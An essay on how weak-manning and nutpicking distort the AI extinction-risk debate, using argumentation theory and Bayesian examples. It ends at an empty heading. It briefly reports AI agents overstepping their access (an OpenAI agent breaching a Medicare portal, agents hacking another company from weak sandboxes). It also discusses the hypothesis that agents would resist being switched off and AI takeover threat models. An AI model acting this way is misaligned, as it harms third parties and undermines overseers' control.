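# Weak-manning and nutpicking in the AI risk debate

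## What weak-manning and nutpicking are

Weak-manning is answering a real but poor argument from an opponent's side as though it were that side's whole case. Nutpicking is presenting a group's most extreme or careless members as typical of the group. A critic who does either can quote accurately and still mislead an audience about the other side, because the quotes are unrepresentative. Philosophers who study argument named weak-manning in 2006, and readers of a political blog named nutpicking the same year. In the dispute over whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently escape human control, people on each side accuse the other of both.

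An invented exchange shows how a weak man differs from a straw man and a hollow man. Mara, an engineer, publishes an essay in favour of slowing AI development. Her main argument is that developers cannot yet check what goals a trained system has acquired, and that this ignorance becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. Near the end she adds that whenever a cleverer species has met a duller one, the duller one has lost. Tom, a columnist, replies that Mara expects today's chatbots to wake up and murder their users. She wrote nothing of the kind, so this is a straw man, a distorted version of an argument attacked in place of the real one. Tom then quotes her sentence about species accurately and points out that dogs, rats and pigeons have done very well out of living beside humans. He is right, but this is a weak man, because he has rebutted a weak argument she did make and left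 her main one unanswered. Finally, he mocks "some people" who want to abolish computers. He names none of them and could not, so this is a hollow man, an argument attributed to opponents that no identifiable person has made.

A fact-checker who had Mara's essay would catch the straw man at once and could ask Tom who wants to abolish computers, but would find no factual error in the weak man.

### Where the terms come from

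Logic textbooks long treated the straw man as misquotation or caricature. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin (2006) identified another form, which depends on selection. Ribeiro (2008) summarizes their distinction in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* In the representation form, a critic misstates the strength of a particular argument. In the selection form, a critic picks a relatively weak opponent and so misstates the strength of the opposition in general, or the state of the debate as a whole.

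Scientific American's *Getting Duped*, by Yvonne Raley and Talisse, brought the term "weak man" to a wider public. Its definition covers both an opposition's weakest arguments and its weakest proponents. In one example, the activist David Horowitz attacked Ward Churchill, a professor with radical views, and then claimed that those views represented a substantial segment of academia, which is nutpicking in this report's terms. *Getting Duped* also explains why listeners miss the weak man more often than the straw man. A caricature resembles the original argument closely enough for an alert listener to reconstruct it, but an accurately quoted bad argument may bear no resemblance to the good ones left out, so the listener has to know those already.

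Aikin and another philosopher, John Casey, added the hollow man in 2011. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey (2014) broke the weak man into three steps: the critic selects the weakest of an opponent's actual arguments, defeats it, and then draws or implies a larger conclusion about the opponent's case or competence. Tom completed the first two steps when he wrote about pigeons, and he left the last to his readers. They identify "some say" as a telltale phrase of the hollow man, because it hides who holds the view and so protects the speaker from a charge of lying. In *Straw man*, Aikin and Casey (2017) describe the whole family of fallacies as misrepresenting the overall intellectual situation in a dispute, which a critic can do without misrepresenting any single sentence.

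They also described the opposite error, the iron man, which is a version of an opponent's argument improved so much that it is no longer theirs. It differs from steelmanning, which means stating the strongest version of a view one rejects before answering it, because it credits people with a case they never made. This can be unfair to third parties, since a critic who rebutted the original, feeble argument now looks like someone who attacked a straw man.

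The term "nutpicking" dates from August 2006, when the blogger Kevin Drum asked readers to name the habit of searching open comment threads for a few wild remarks and presenting them as evidence that liberals are mad. The winning entry, announced in Washington Monthly's *Nutpicking*, came from a commenter called BlueMan. Drum thought the practice almost refuted itself, since a critic who can find nothing better than anonymous commenters has shown that the madness is rare. In Mother Jones in 2019, he widened the definition to include reporters who search Twitter for outrageous posts without checking whether anybody follows the people who wrote them.

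### The concerned and the sceptics

The concerned are people who think AI poses a serious risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Their main claim is that AI systems will come to surpass human abilities, and that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what people want. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) supports the first part by arguing that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that nobody has given a compelling reason why progress should level off just short of human ability. On the second part, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one.

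They disagree widely about the odds. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has given figures of one in five and one in three, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit to warn about AI, says about 80%. They also disagree about remedies. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes two camps. One wants worried employees to quit the AI companies and warn the world. The other, which includes Alexander, wants safety-minded companies to build the dangerous systems first and use their lead to make those systems safe. Buterin rejects the build-first plan, so his account of it is a hostile summary, meaning one written by an opponent.

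The sceptics think the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control is negligible, badly argued for or a distraction. These are different complaints, and many people make only one. The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known advocate of the view that people worried about AI risk misunderstand intelligence. He argues that they treat it as a single quantity of power that can grow towards omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and poor at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. They add that calling it normal is "not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

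Other sceptics are alarmed about AI, but not about human extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI already does harm and that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day. He doubts that this would lead to the death of every human being, and says he has never seen anyone work through that step with sophistication. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that AI is already doing damage in fields such as war and health care, and that exaggerated accounts of what it can do have encouraged this. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, takes an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as evidence that the real danger is mundane, and blames the companies' fixation on a machine god for making it worse. Quoting any one of these people as "the sceptical view"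 means selecting one position from several.

The border between the camps is also not sharp. *Most arguments for AI doom are either bad or weak* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write. Its author dismisses every argument for doom they know of, yet gives doom a probability of 2 to 20%, which they call very low by the forum's standards but many people outside the forum would find terrifying.

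### Strength and representativeness

It is easy to confuse how good an argument is with how many people on its side rely on it. Weak-manning means singling out a side's weak arguments, while nutpicking means singling out its unrepresentative ones. Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) combines the two by defining a weak man as a terrible argument that only a few unrepresentative people hold. His main example is an atheist who condemns religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals. The example fits his definition because the church is both wrong-headed and tiny. But many bad arguments are popular, and the combined definition excludes them.

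The later essay *What are the limits of the weak man* separates the two scales. Together they give four combinations, which the table illustrates with examples from the AI debate. "Representative" here means common among a side's members as a whole. Placing the examples is a matter of judgement, and a partisan of either side would move some of them.

| | From the concerned | From the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
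| **Strong and representative** | Each generation of models outdoes the last, and nobody can yet verify what goals a model has. | Institutions take up new technology slowly, which leaves time to find and correct failures. |
| **Strong but unrepresentative** | A mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, agents with most goals do better by staying switched on. | Even granting a hostile superintelligence, killing every last human is far harder than winning a war. |
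| **Weak but representative** | AI will be powerful, powerful things are unpredictable, so AI could doom us all. | The companies talk about extinction only to win regulation that shuts out their rivals. |
| **Weak and unrepresentative** | A chatbot told a user that it hates people, so the uprising has begun. | Language models cannot even add two and one. |

Weak but popular arguments cause the most confusion. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, attacks the claim that AI companies invented the danger for profit, and reports that the most popular version is about regulation written to suit large incumbents. He replies that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a philosopher's essay from the month before, makes the regulatory argument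 in earnest, so Alexander is not attacking a hollow man. The argument is apparently common, but rebutting it does not address the reasoning of Pinker or Marcus. Alexander's essay would weak-man the sceptics only if he or a reader treated it as an answer to all of them, and he presents it as settling one easy question among many hard ones.

*What are the limits of the weak man* quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who gives a reason to expect many such cases. Thomas Aquinas may have supplied some of the best arguments for Christianity, but few Christians believe because they read theology. A three-sentence argument is unlikely to be very good, but it is much more likely to spread than a long one. The same probably holds for beliefs about AI, in which case a side's most common arguments are noticeably worse than its best ones.

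Whether an argument is typical of a group also depends on who is counted as a member. The same essay notes that many people who accept evolution wrongly think that individual animals evolve during their lifetimes. This error may be fairly typical of people who accept evolution, but hardly any biology professors make it. Similarly, someone who calls an argument about AI "typical of the doomers" could mean people who share alarming posts or people who publish alignment research, and the claim could be true of one group and false of the other.

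Strength is even harder to settle, because surveys can show how many people hold a view but not whether it is any good, and the two sides rank the same arguments differently. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that consumes human bodies as raw material for paperclips. Many people concerned about AI risk regard that story as a simplified illustration of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on. Pinker could sincerely believe he has chosen a fair example, while they believe he has answered a caricature of their argument.

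### Two layers of selection

Most people learn what a side thinks from somebody else, often from an opponent. The side usually publishes the arguments it considers good, and from what it has published, its opponents usually repeat the ones they consider bad.

Suppose a group has ten arguments and publishes the best five. A critic reads the five and answers the two that are easiest to rebut. Someone who knows the group only through the critic sees its fourth- and fifth-best arguments, but not the three stronger ones the critic skipped or the five weaker ones the group never published.

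In practice, a side may publish what is vivid rather than what is sound. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, includes an ending in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens by accurately quoting that passage. Its drama probably appealed to both the forecasters and Pinker, though neither would say that the case for or against AI risk depends on the drones.

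A side may also choose what to publish because it sounds respectable. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If Coxon is right, a sceptic who answers only the published case is answering a milder version of what some people worried about AI risk believe. *What are the limits of the weak man* describes a related habit, "sanewashing": the more careful supporters of a cause replace its crude arguments with better ones, then insist that everybody always meant the better ones. A critic who keeps answering the crude arguments will be accused of weak-manning, even if most supporters still use them.

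Nutpicking often skips the first layer. No editor or colleague on the side has approved the comments in an open thread, so a critic can choose from all of them, including those the side would have rejected.

Opponents also choose how to word the claims they pass on. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, responded to Narayanan and Kapoor by listing six of their theses to argue against. One is that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". The group wrote that phrase itself to summarize a longer argument, though it also debated both men and links to the recordings, which is more than most critics do. Narayanan and Kapoor have since published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, partly to clear up common confusions about their claims.

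## Argumentation theory: when answering a weak argument is a fault

### How an accurate quotation misleads

Everything Tom wrote about the pigeons was true. He never said that Mara had nothing better to offer, but his readers could easily think so. Philosophers call such an unstated suggestion an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* defines it as meaning or suggesting one thing by saying something else. In the best-known example from H. P. Grice, who coined the term, a professor writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because a professor who could have praised the student's philosophy would have done so.

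Aikin and Casey explain the weak man in the same way. Grice held that listeners assume speakers are trying to be truthful and relevant. Someone reading a reply to one side of a dispute will therefore tend to reason like this:

1. The critic has set out to answer this side and is trying to tell me what matters.
2. The critic has answered one argument and mentioned no others.
3. If the critic knew of a better argument, answering this one would be beside the point.
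4. So this is the best argument the side has, as far as the critic can see.
5. It fails, so the side has no case.

The critic states only the refutation. Readers infer the rest, so the critic can truthfully deny having said it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "misleading without lying" among the purposes that implicature serves.

The words "as far as the critic can see" matter because a critic who knows of a stronger argument and hides it is deceiving people, while one who sincerely believes the weak argument is the best available is honestly mistaken and at worst has not read enough. Readers can seldom tell which has happened.

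The inference also depends on what readers expect. Most people would read a column headed "Why Mara is wrong" as a verdict on her whole essay, but nobody would if Tom had headed it "One bad sentence in Mara's essay". He could have cancelled the implicature by adding that her main argument lay elsewhere. Mara is harder to mislead because she knows what she wrote, though even she might waste her reply on the point about pigeons. *Fooling the Victim* (Stevens 2021) quotes Aikin and Casey's observation that people usually aim a straw man at an audience and not at the opponent. This is also true of the weak man.

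### Treating the matter as closed

Every reply leaves something out, so a rule against answering anything but the best argument would condemn nearly all criticism. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, first presented in 2013, Aikin and Casey argue that picking a weak argument is not a fault in itself but becomes one when the critic uses the victory to end the discussion too early or to make the opponent look too incompetent to deserve a hearing.

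Aikin and Casey illustrate the difference with invented conversations. Serenity gives several reasons for eating local food: it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, it is not shipped across the country, and it supports nearby farms. Archer replies that the fuel savings from transport are tiny, so the whole movement is ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, but he treats the argument as settled without addressing the farms. In another conversation, Brad says he has heard quite a few arguments against gay marriage. Angelina mentions a blogger who claimed that it would leave nothing to stop him marrying his box turtle. She has picked what is probably the worst argument, but they both know there are others, and she draws no conclusion about those. Aikin and Casey see nothing wrong with her reply.

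Their condition does not settle every case, because they also accept that some views deserve only a cursory dismissal. Whether a critic has closed the discussion too early depends on whether the remaining arguments were worth hearing, and partisans disagree about that. A sceptic who thinks the case for AI risk contains no good arguments will see no harm in stopping after answering the paperclip maximiser argument. Readers can still check whether a critic has declared the matter closed, which is easier than ranking the arguments.

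In *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, Ribeiro asked whether professors commit the selection form of the fallacy simply by doing their job. According to *Don't Feed The Trolls*, teachers have three reasons for using a weaker opponent: the opponent's historical interest, ease of teaching, and the availability of material. Exercises in logic textbooks are even full of arguments that few sensible people would make. Aikin and Casey excuse these practices because the teacher is trying to help students recognise a type of mistake, not to discredit anybody.

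That seems right for textbook exercises, but less so for a reading list. Students know less than almost any other audience about what the teacher left out, and they reasonably expect the teacher to have chosen well. Strong sceptical texts would be particularly hard to find for a course on AI risk, because rigorous academic statements of the sceptical case are scarce and few people want to write a whole book arguing that a disaster won't happen. A lecturer who sets a long book by someone worried about AI risk beside a short newspaper column by a sceptic may leave students thinking that the column is the best the sceptics can do. The lecturer can prevent this by telling students why the column is on the list.

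### What repeated attacks do to a group

Aikin and Casey noted in 2017 that straw-man arguments have lasting effects on the communities they convince, but their examples are single exchanges. Alexander's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) is about the cumulative effect of many such attacks.

Alexander starts from a quarrel on the blogging site Tumblr. Alice writes that she hates people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism. Beth, who diagnosed herself after careful research, objects. Read literally, Alice's complaint was not about Beth, so Alexander asks why Beth did not simply agree with her. He answers that Beth expected people to judge careful and careless self-diagnosers alike.

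He describes several ways this could happen. Attacks can change which members people picture when they think of a group. Most people consider a sparrow a more typical bird than an ostrich, but someone raised among ostriches would not. Similarly, someone whose standard examples of religious people are Pope Francis and the Dalai Lama will think about religion differently from someone who pictures the inquisitor Torquemada and Fred Phelps of the Westboro Baptist Church. A critic can move people from one set of examples to the other without saying anything false.

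Alexander also thinks that watching a terrible argument lose makes people less receptive to better arguments for the same conclusion. He calls this the inoculation effect, and suggests that atheists who have beaten creationism often enough may never need to answer any other argument for religion. Experiments on persuasion can test this psychological claim.

The last effect is on moderates. Alexander imagines a Jewish man in tsarist Russia who hears daily about a Jew who killed a Christian child, the death of Christ, and greedy Jewish bankers. None of these remarks is about him, and objecting to any one of them would seem pedantic. Then a neighbour refuses to repay him a loan, confident that everybody will side with a Christian against a Jew. He therefore has good reason to defend other Jews even when he dislikes their conduct, because he cannot count on others to distinguish him from them.

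Criticism that is explicitly limited to part of a group is a problem for the implicature account. A critic who writes "some religious people" or "the fanatics among them" has cancelled any suggestion that these people are typical. Alexander doubts that this helps much, since the audience still hears only about fanatics. A hundred remarks could each satisfy Aikin and Casey and together cause the harm he fears. The weakness of his own account is that if the harm comes from accumulation, it is hard to blame any single remark, and almost any criticism of a bad member of a group adds a little to the total.

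Alexander also thinks that people harmed by an unrepresentative minority have a right to complain about it, even though their complaints will unfairly reflect on everyone else in the group. Suppose that members of the Westboro Baptist Church throw bricks through an atheist's window, and other believers tell him to stop complaining because he is making religion look bad. In Alexander's view, the atheist may still complain. By the same reasoning, an engineer who receives death threats from somebody convinced that she is ending the world may say so publicly without first summarising the best research on AI risk.

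In September 2026 Alexander was in a position similar to Beth's. He told Pinker on Twitter that he had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous", and accused him of repeating personal attacks on people worried about AI. Pinker answered that he had never criticised Alexander, and that rationalists should not confuse attacking an idea with attacking a person. This reply is fair if taken literally, but Pinker had called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, and it is much harder to claim exemption from "most" than from Alice's "frivolously". Onlookers who accept his judgement are likely to apply it to Alexander, one of the best-known people making the case.

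### The defence that many people believe it

Critics who answer a poor argument often defend themselves by pointing out that many people believe it. Aikin and Casey accept this up to a point, saying that weak-manning can usefully clear away bad arguments that have many adherents and take up room in a debate. Popular mistakes influence voters and governments, so somebody ought to correct them. But this defence justifies only answering the argument, not concluding that the other side has lost. It also depends on many people believing the argument, which critics seldom show, although surveys could often settle it.

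A dispute about Yann LeCun shows when the defence holds and when it fails. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he attributed to Hinton the view that a more intelligent entity "is going to want to take over the world". LeCun replied that intelligence and the desire to dominate are unrelated. He argued that evolution gave that desire to social species with hierarchies, such as humans, while orangutans are clever but solitary and have no wish to dominate.

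Specialists who worry about AI mostly rely on instrumental convergence, which does not require a system to desire dominance or care about power for its own sake. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, complained that LeCun wrote as though people feared malevolent AI, and said he knew of nobody who did. The science journalist Tom Chivers has also expressed frustration with LeCun.

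A forum user shared Chivers's frustration but defended LeCun against the charge of attacking a straw man. They agreed that almost nobody in AI safety makes the argument he was answering, but said that many members of the public do think about AI this way, and that LeCun might reasonably care more about what this much larger group believes. He might also fear losing the political battle to naive versions of the argument if he focused on the best ones.

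Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun believes AI executives who warn of extinction are harming everybody, including a public that is already terrified. This concern for the public fits the defence, but does not show that he chooses his arguments with the public in mind. Another participant in the forum discussion doubted that he had any strategy and thought he simply regarded fears of extinction as fringe extremism.

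One reply was that the defence fails when LeCun is addressing a specialist. If he gives the same answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, he is misdescribing Yudkowsky's view, and what the public believes is irrelevant. The defence has a similar problem with the passage in TIME. The magazine's readers are the general public, but LeCun presented the argument as Hinton's. He answered a real argument if Hinton does reason this way, but otherwise he attacked a straw man, however popular the argument is.

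Another participant asked only that LeCun mention that there were better arguments when he answered the public. LeCun's defender would have liked that too, but suspected that LeCun did not think the other arguments were much better.

LeCun has answered the stronger argument. In 2019 he shared "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he had written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and a long discussion followed with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, among others. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it. LeCun argued that the danger would be real only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them moronic goals and no safeguards. People concerned about AI risk reply that nobody yet knows how to specify safe goals, so avoiding the mistake takes more than common sense.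 Whoever is right, the complaint that LeCun avoids the strong argument is fairer when directed at particular remarks than at his whole career, because somebody who hears only about the orangutans will not know that the 2019 debate took place.

LeCun has less of a defence on the question of competence. He told Forlini that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is "deluded", and that paranoia leads effective altruists in the AI companies to make poor decisions. (Effective altruism is a movement that has put much of its effort into AI risk.) In the same interview he gave a technical explanation for why OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. He said they did what people had asked of them, inside badly designed sandboxes. An opponent can investigate the sandboxes and dispute that explanation, whereas a diagnosis of paranoia gives the audience a reason not to listen to the opponent's reply.

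In a 2026 update to the original post, LeCun's defender wrote that the naive view that AI systems would have human-like psychological traits seems to have turned out more correct than people expected, because the models learn from most of the internet. The defender guessed that this influence would weaken over time, but had no hard evidence. If the defender is right about the traits, the popular argument was stronger than the people arguing over it assumed. LeCun's reply to it would also need more work, since a machine that did not evolve could still learn to want power from human writing.

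### The iron man

Defending the public's fears can lead to the opposite fault. Suppose a man says that robots will hate us, and LeCun answers him. A specialist then objects that the real concern is instrumental convergence and that LeCun has missed the point. LeCun answered what the man said, but the specialist has replaced that argument with a better one and made LeCun look careless for rebutting the original.

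Aikin and Casey take their example from American politics. In 2012 Lesley Stahl of CBS asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in Congress, how his party could oppose all tax rises when Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever done so. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall by the end of Reagan's presidency, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The blogger's claim was much easier to defend than Cantor's, but Stahl had not disputed it.

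Improving somebody's argument is often a kindness. When a student complains vaguely that nobody could choose principles of justice without knowing who they were, a professor may turn this into a serious objection to the philosopher John Rawls, and so teach the student how to make one. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, use the difference between good and bad cases to mark the limits of open-mindedness. They had already listed four signs of a bad case in *Don’t Feed The Trolls*:

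- The improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed.
- Working on it would take time that more important questions need.
- Taking the speaker seriously would encourage more bad arguments.
- The improvement makes earlier critics look as though they attacked a straw man.

The philosopher Michael Veber objects to steelmanning on behalf of the person whose argument is being improved. In an article excerpted in Daily Nous' *Opposing Orthodoxy about Heterodoxy* (2025), he writes that he would rather opponents engage with what he said than with what they think he should have said. He thinks that when two people disagree deeply, steelmanning can "paternalistically change the subject". He suggests criticising the original argument and offering any better version separately, for the other person to accept or reject. This approach would suit the AI debate because it separates ordinary people's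 fears from specialists' arguments and lets a critic answer both.

### A test for readers

To judge whether a critic was wrong to answer a weak argument, a reader can start with what the critic claims to have refuted, which is usually stated in the headline and the last paragraph. Refuting one argument is enough to show that it fails, but to show that the people who make it have no case, the critic would have to refute many more.

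An argument's popularity is a good reason to answer it when the audience might believe it, but not when replying to a specialist who doesn't. Nor is it a good reason to attribute the argument to that specialist.

The reader should then check whether the critic acknowledges the stronger argument. A vague remark that other arguments exist is not much help, because it does not tell anyone what to look for. It is enough for the critic to name the argument that opponents consider their best, which the critic can do without agreeing that it is stronger or thinking that any of their arguments are good.

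Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), who founded a company that aims to automate work, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer. They explain that they chose Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because it comes closest to a canonical case. Their readers know what they picked and why, and can discount their reply if they think the best case is elsewhere.

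Alexander went further in his October 2026 reply to Pinker. He answered the four arguments listed in Pinker's letter, in Pinker's order, so he could not pick out the weakest. He also called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and said he would go on to impugn Pinker's honour. His choice of arguments was fair, but a reader who accepts all four answers still has to decide separately whether Pinker deserved the attack on his honour.

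## Probability theory: how far a hand-picked bad example should move a reader

A reader who notices that Tom picked Mara's worst argument still has to decide how much it should count. Ignoring it seems wrong because it was bad and she did make it, but treating it as typical of her reasoning also seems wrong because Tom went looking for it. Probability theory can give a rough answer, which depends mostly on how many arguments Tom looked through to find it.

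### A side with twenty arguments

Suppose a side has n arguments for its view. Call an argument sound if it survives scrutiny and gives the view some support. If the side's case is good, each argument has a probability of 0.9 of being sound, independently of the others. If the case is poor, the probability is 0.5. Even a good case will therefore contain unsound arguments, about two in every 20. The reader does not know whether the case is good or poor and starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance.

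Imagine that the reader picks one argument at random and it proves unsound. The probability of this was 0.1 if the case is good and 0.5 if it is poor. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the reader's new confidence that the case is good:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.17

The reader's probability should fall from 50% to about 17%. We can measure the example's force by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Here the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5.

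Now suppose that a hostile critic reads all 20 arguments and will report an unsound one if there are any. The reader again learns of one unsound argument, but this time the evidence is that a search of 20 turned up at least one. The calculation has three steps:

1. The probability that all 20 arguments are sound is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122 if the case is good, and 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, if it is poor.
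2. The probability that the critic finds something to report is therefore 1 − 0.122 = 0.878 if the case is good, and almost exactly 1 if it is poor.
3. The two starting probabilities are equal and cancel out, so the reader's new confidence is 0.878 ÷ (0.878 + 1) ≈ 0.47.

The reader's confidence that the case is good should fall only from 50% to about 47%. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 5 to 1.14, because the critic was likely to find a bad argument whether or not the case was good.

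With a pool of only three arguments, the probability that all are sound is 0.729 if the case is good and 0.125 if it is poor. The critic therefore has an unsound one to report with probability 0.271 or 0.875 respectively, and the reader's probability that the case is good should fall to 0.271 ÷ (0.271 + 0.875), or about 24%. The table gives the results for other pools.

| Arguments checked | Chance of finding a bad one, good case | Chance of finding a bad one, poor case | Reader's confidence after a bad example | Reader's confidence if the critic finds none |
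|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 87.5% | 24% | 85% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 99.9% | 39% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 87.8% | over 99.99% | 47% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 99.5% | over 99.99% | 49.9% | over 99.99% |

How far a bad example should move a reader depends on how many arguments the critic checked, which may be fewer than the side has made. If a critic reads three of the 20 arguments at random and finds a bad one, the reader's probability should fall to 24%, the same as if the side had made only three. A bad example can therefore be stronger evidence when the critic has read few arguments than when the critic has read many.

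Several bad examples can still damage a case. If a critic searches all 20 arguments for two unsound ones and finds them, the reader's confidence that the case is good should fall to 38%. If the critic looks for five and finds them, it should fall to 4%, because a good case seldom contains that many unsound arguments.

### The same report from different critics

Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the general point in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin biased two to one towards either heads or tails. Somebody flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

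He gives no figures, but they are easy to work out. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing the results, the probability of a bias towards heads is 89%. If the speaker looked at all ten and picked three heads to mention, it is 59%. If the speaker mentioned every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.

How far a critic's bad example should move a reader also depends on how the critic chose it. Suppose a critic has read all 20 of a side's arguments, promises to list every unsound one, and lists only one. The other 19 must be sound, so the reader should become more than 99.99% confident that the case is good. A complete list of five unsound arguments would still leave the reader 68% confident, but a list of six would leave the reader only 19% confident. A critic who picks one bad argument to write about might publish the same column as a critic who can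 find only one, but the implications would be opposite.

Economists have studied the same problem in advertising and sales. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who has many facts about a product and a buyer who has time to hear only a few. The salesman may leave facts out but may not lie. In the outcome Milgrom describes, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the omitted facts are no better than the worst one reported. A hostile critic, by contrast, shows the reader a side's worst arguments, so the reader should assume that the rest are no worse, even though presenting a weak man implies that they are no better.

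A reader who went from 50% to 17% after reading a thorough critic would be treating the one argument shown as the only one the critic examined. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) calls a similar mistake a naive belief, in which the receiver assumes that the sender has disclosed every result they obtained.

People allow for selection, but not enough. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this on 414 students in New York. In one version of their game, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. A "sender" saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show one ball to a "receiver", who guessed how likely the urn was to be red. The sender earned more when the guess was higher.

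When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance of red at 82% on average, which is the right answer if senders always show an A. When the sender had 50 balls to choose from, the average guess was 64%. But 50 draws from a yellow urn will include at least one A 99.5% of the time, so if every sender had shown their best ball, the right answer would have been barely above 50%. Some senders with a yellow urn declined to mislead the receiver, though, so an A was still some evidence for red. Even allowing for this, guesses in the 50-ball version were about ten percentage points too high on average.

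A reader can also discount a hand-picked example too much. The reader in the worked example ends at 47%, not 50%, because a critic searching a good case for a bad example would sometimes have found nothing. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, observes that building a convincing argument takes effort, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot do it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. Someone who has read Mara's essay already knows what Tom left out, and can judge his point about pigeons on its merits.

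### Extremists in a large group

The pool is usually much larger when a critic picks people instead of arguments. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, and a reader thinks it equally likely that extremists make up one in 1,000 of them or one in 100. The probability that the movement contains at least one extremist is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995 in the first case and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or almost exactly 1, in the second. A critic who searches the whole movement is almost certain to find one either way, so the example should lower the reader's probability for the one-in-1,000 figure only from 50% to 49.999%.

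If the reader instead picked one member at random and that person was an extremist, the probability that extremists are rare would fall from 50% to 9%.

Adding more examples doesn't help a reader much while the critic has plenty left. The movement would contain about ten extremists if they were rare and about 100 if they were common. A critic who exposed a new one every day would probably run out in under two weeks in the first case, but could continue for more than three months in the second. For the first week, a reader could hardly tell which case was true.

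Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) shows how persuasive a collection of hand-picked examples can be. It opens with a long list of real news stories about cardiologists who performed needless surgery, harassed colleagues or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. It then says that its author chose the profession more or less at random and knows of no evidence that cardiologists are worse than anybody else. The title refers to Alyssa Vance's "Chinese robber fallacy", which means blaming a group for a problem that other groups have just as much. There are more than a billion Chinese people, so if one in 1,000 is a robber, a critic can give a million true examples without showing that Chinese people are unusually likely to rob.

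The essay also asks readers how many stories of police brutality they have heard, and then how many police officers they think there are in the United States. Few readers have even a rough figure in mind. Someone who guessed 100,000 and then learned that there were 500,000 should cut their estimate of the rate of brutality by four-fifths, even though the stories are the same. Similarly, a sceptic's collection of 30 unhinged posts by people worried about AI would be alarming if 200 people had written about the subject that month, but unremarkable if two million had. Slate Star Codex suggests asking whether the rate is rising and whether it is higher than in comparable groups. Examples alone can't answer either question, however many there are.

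### When the critic finds nothing

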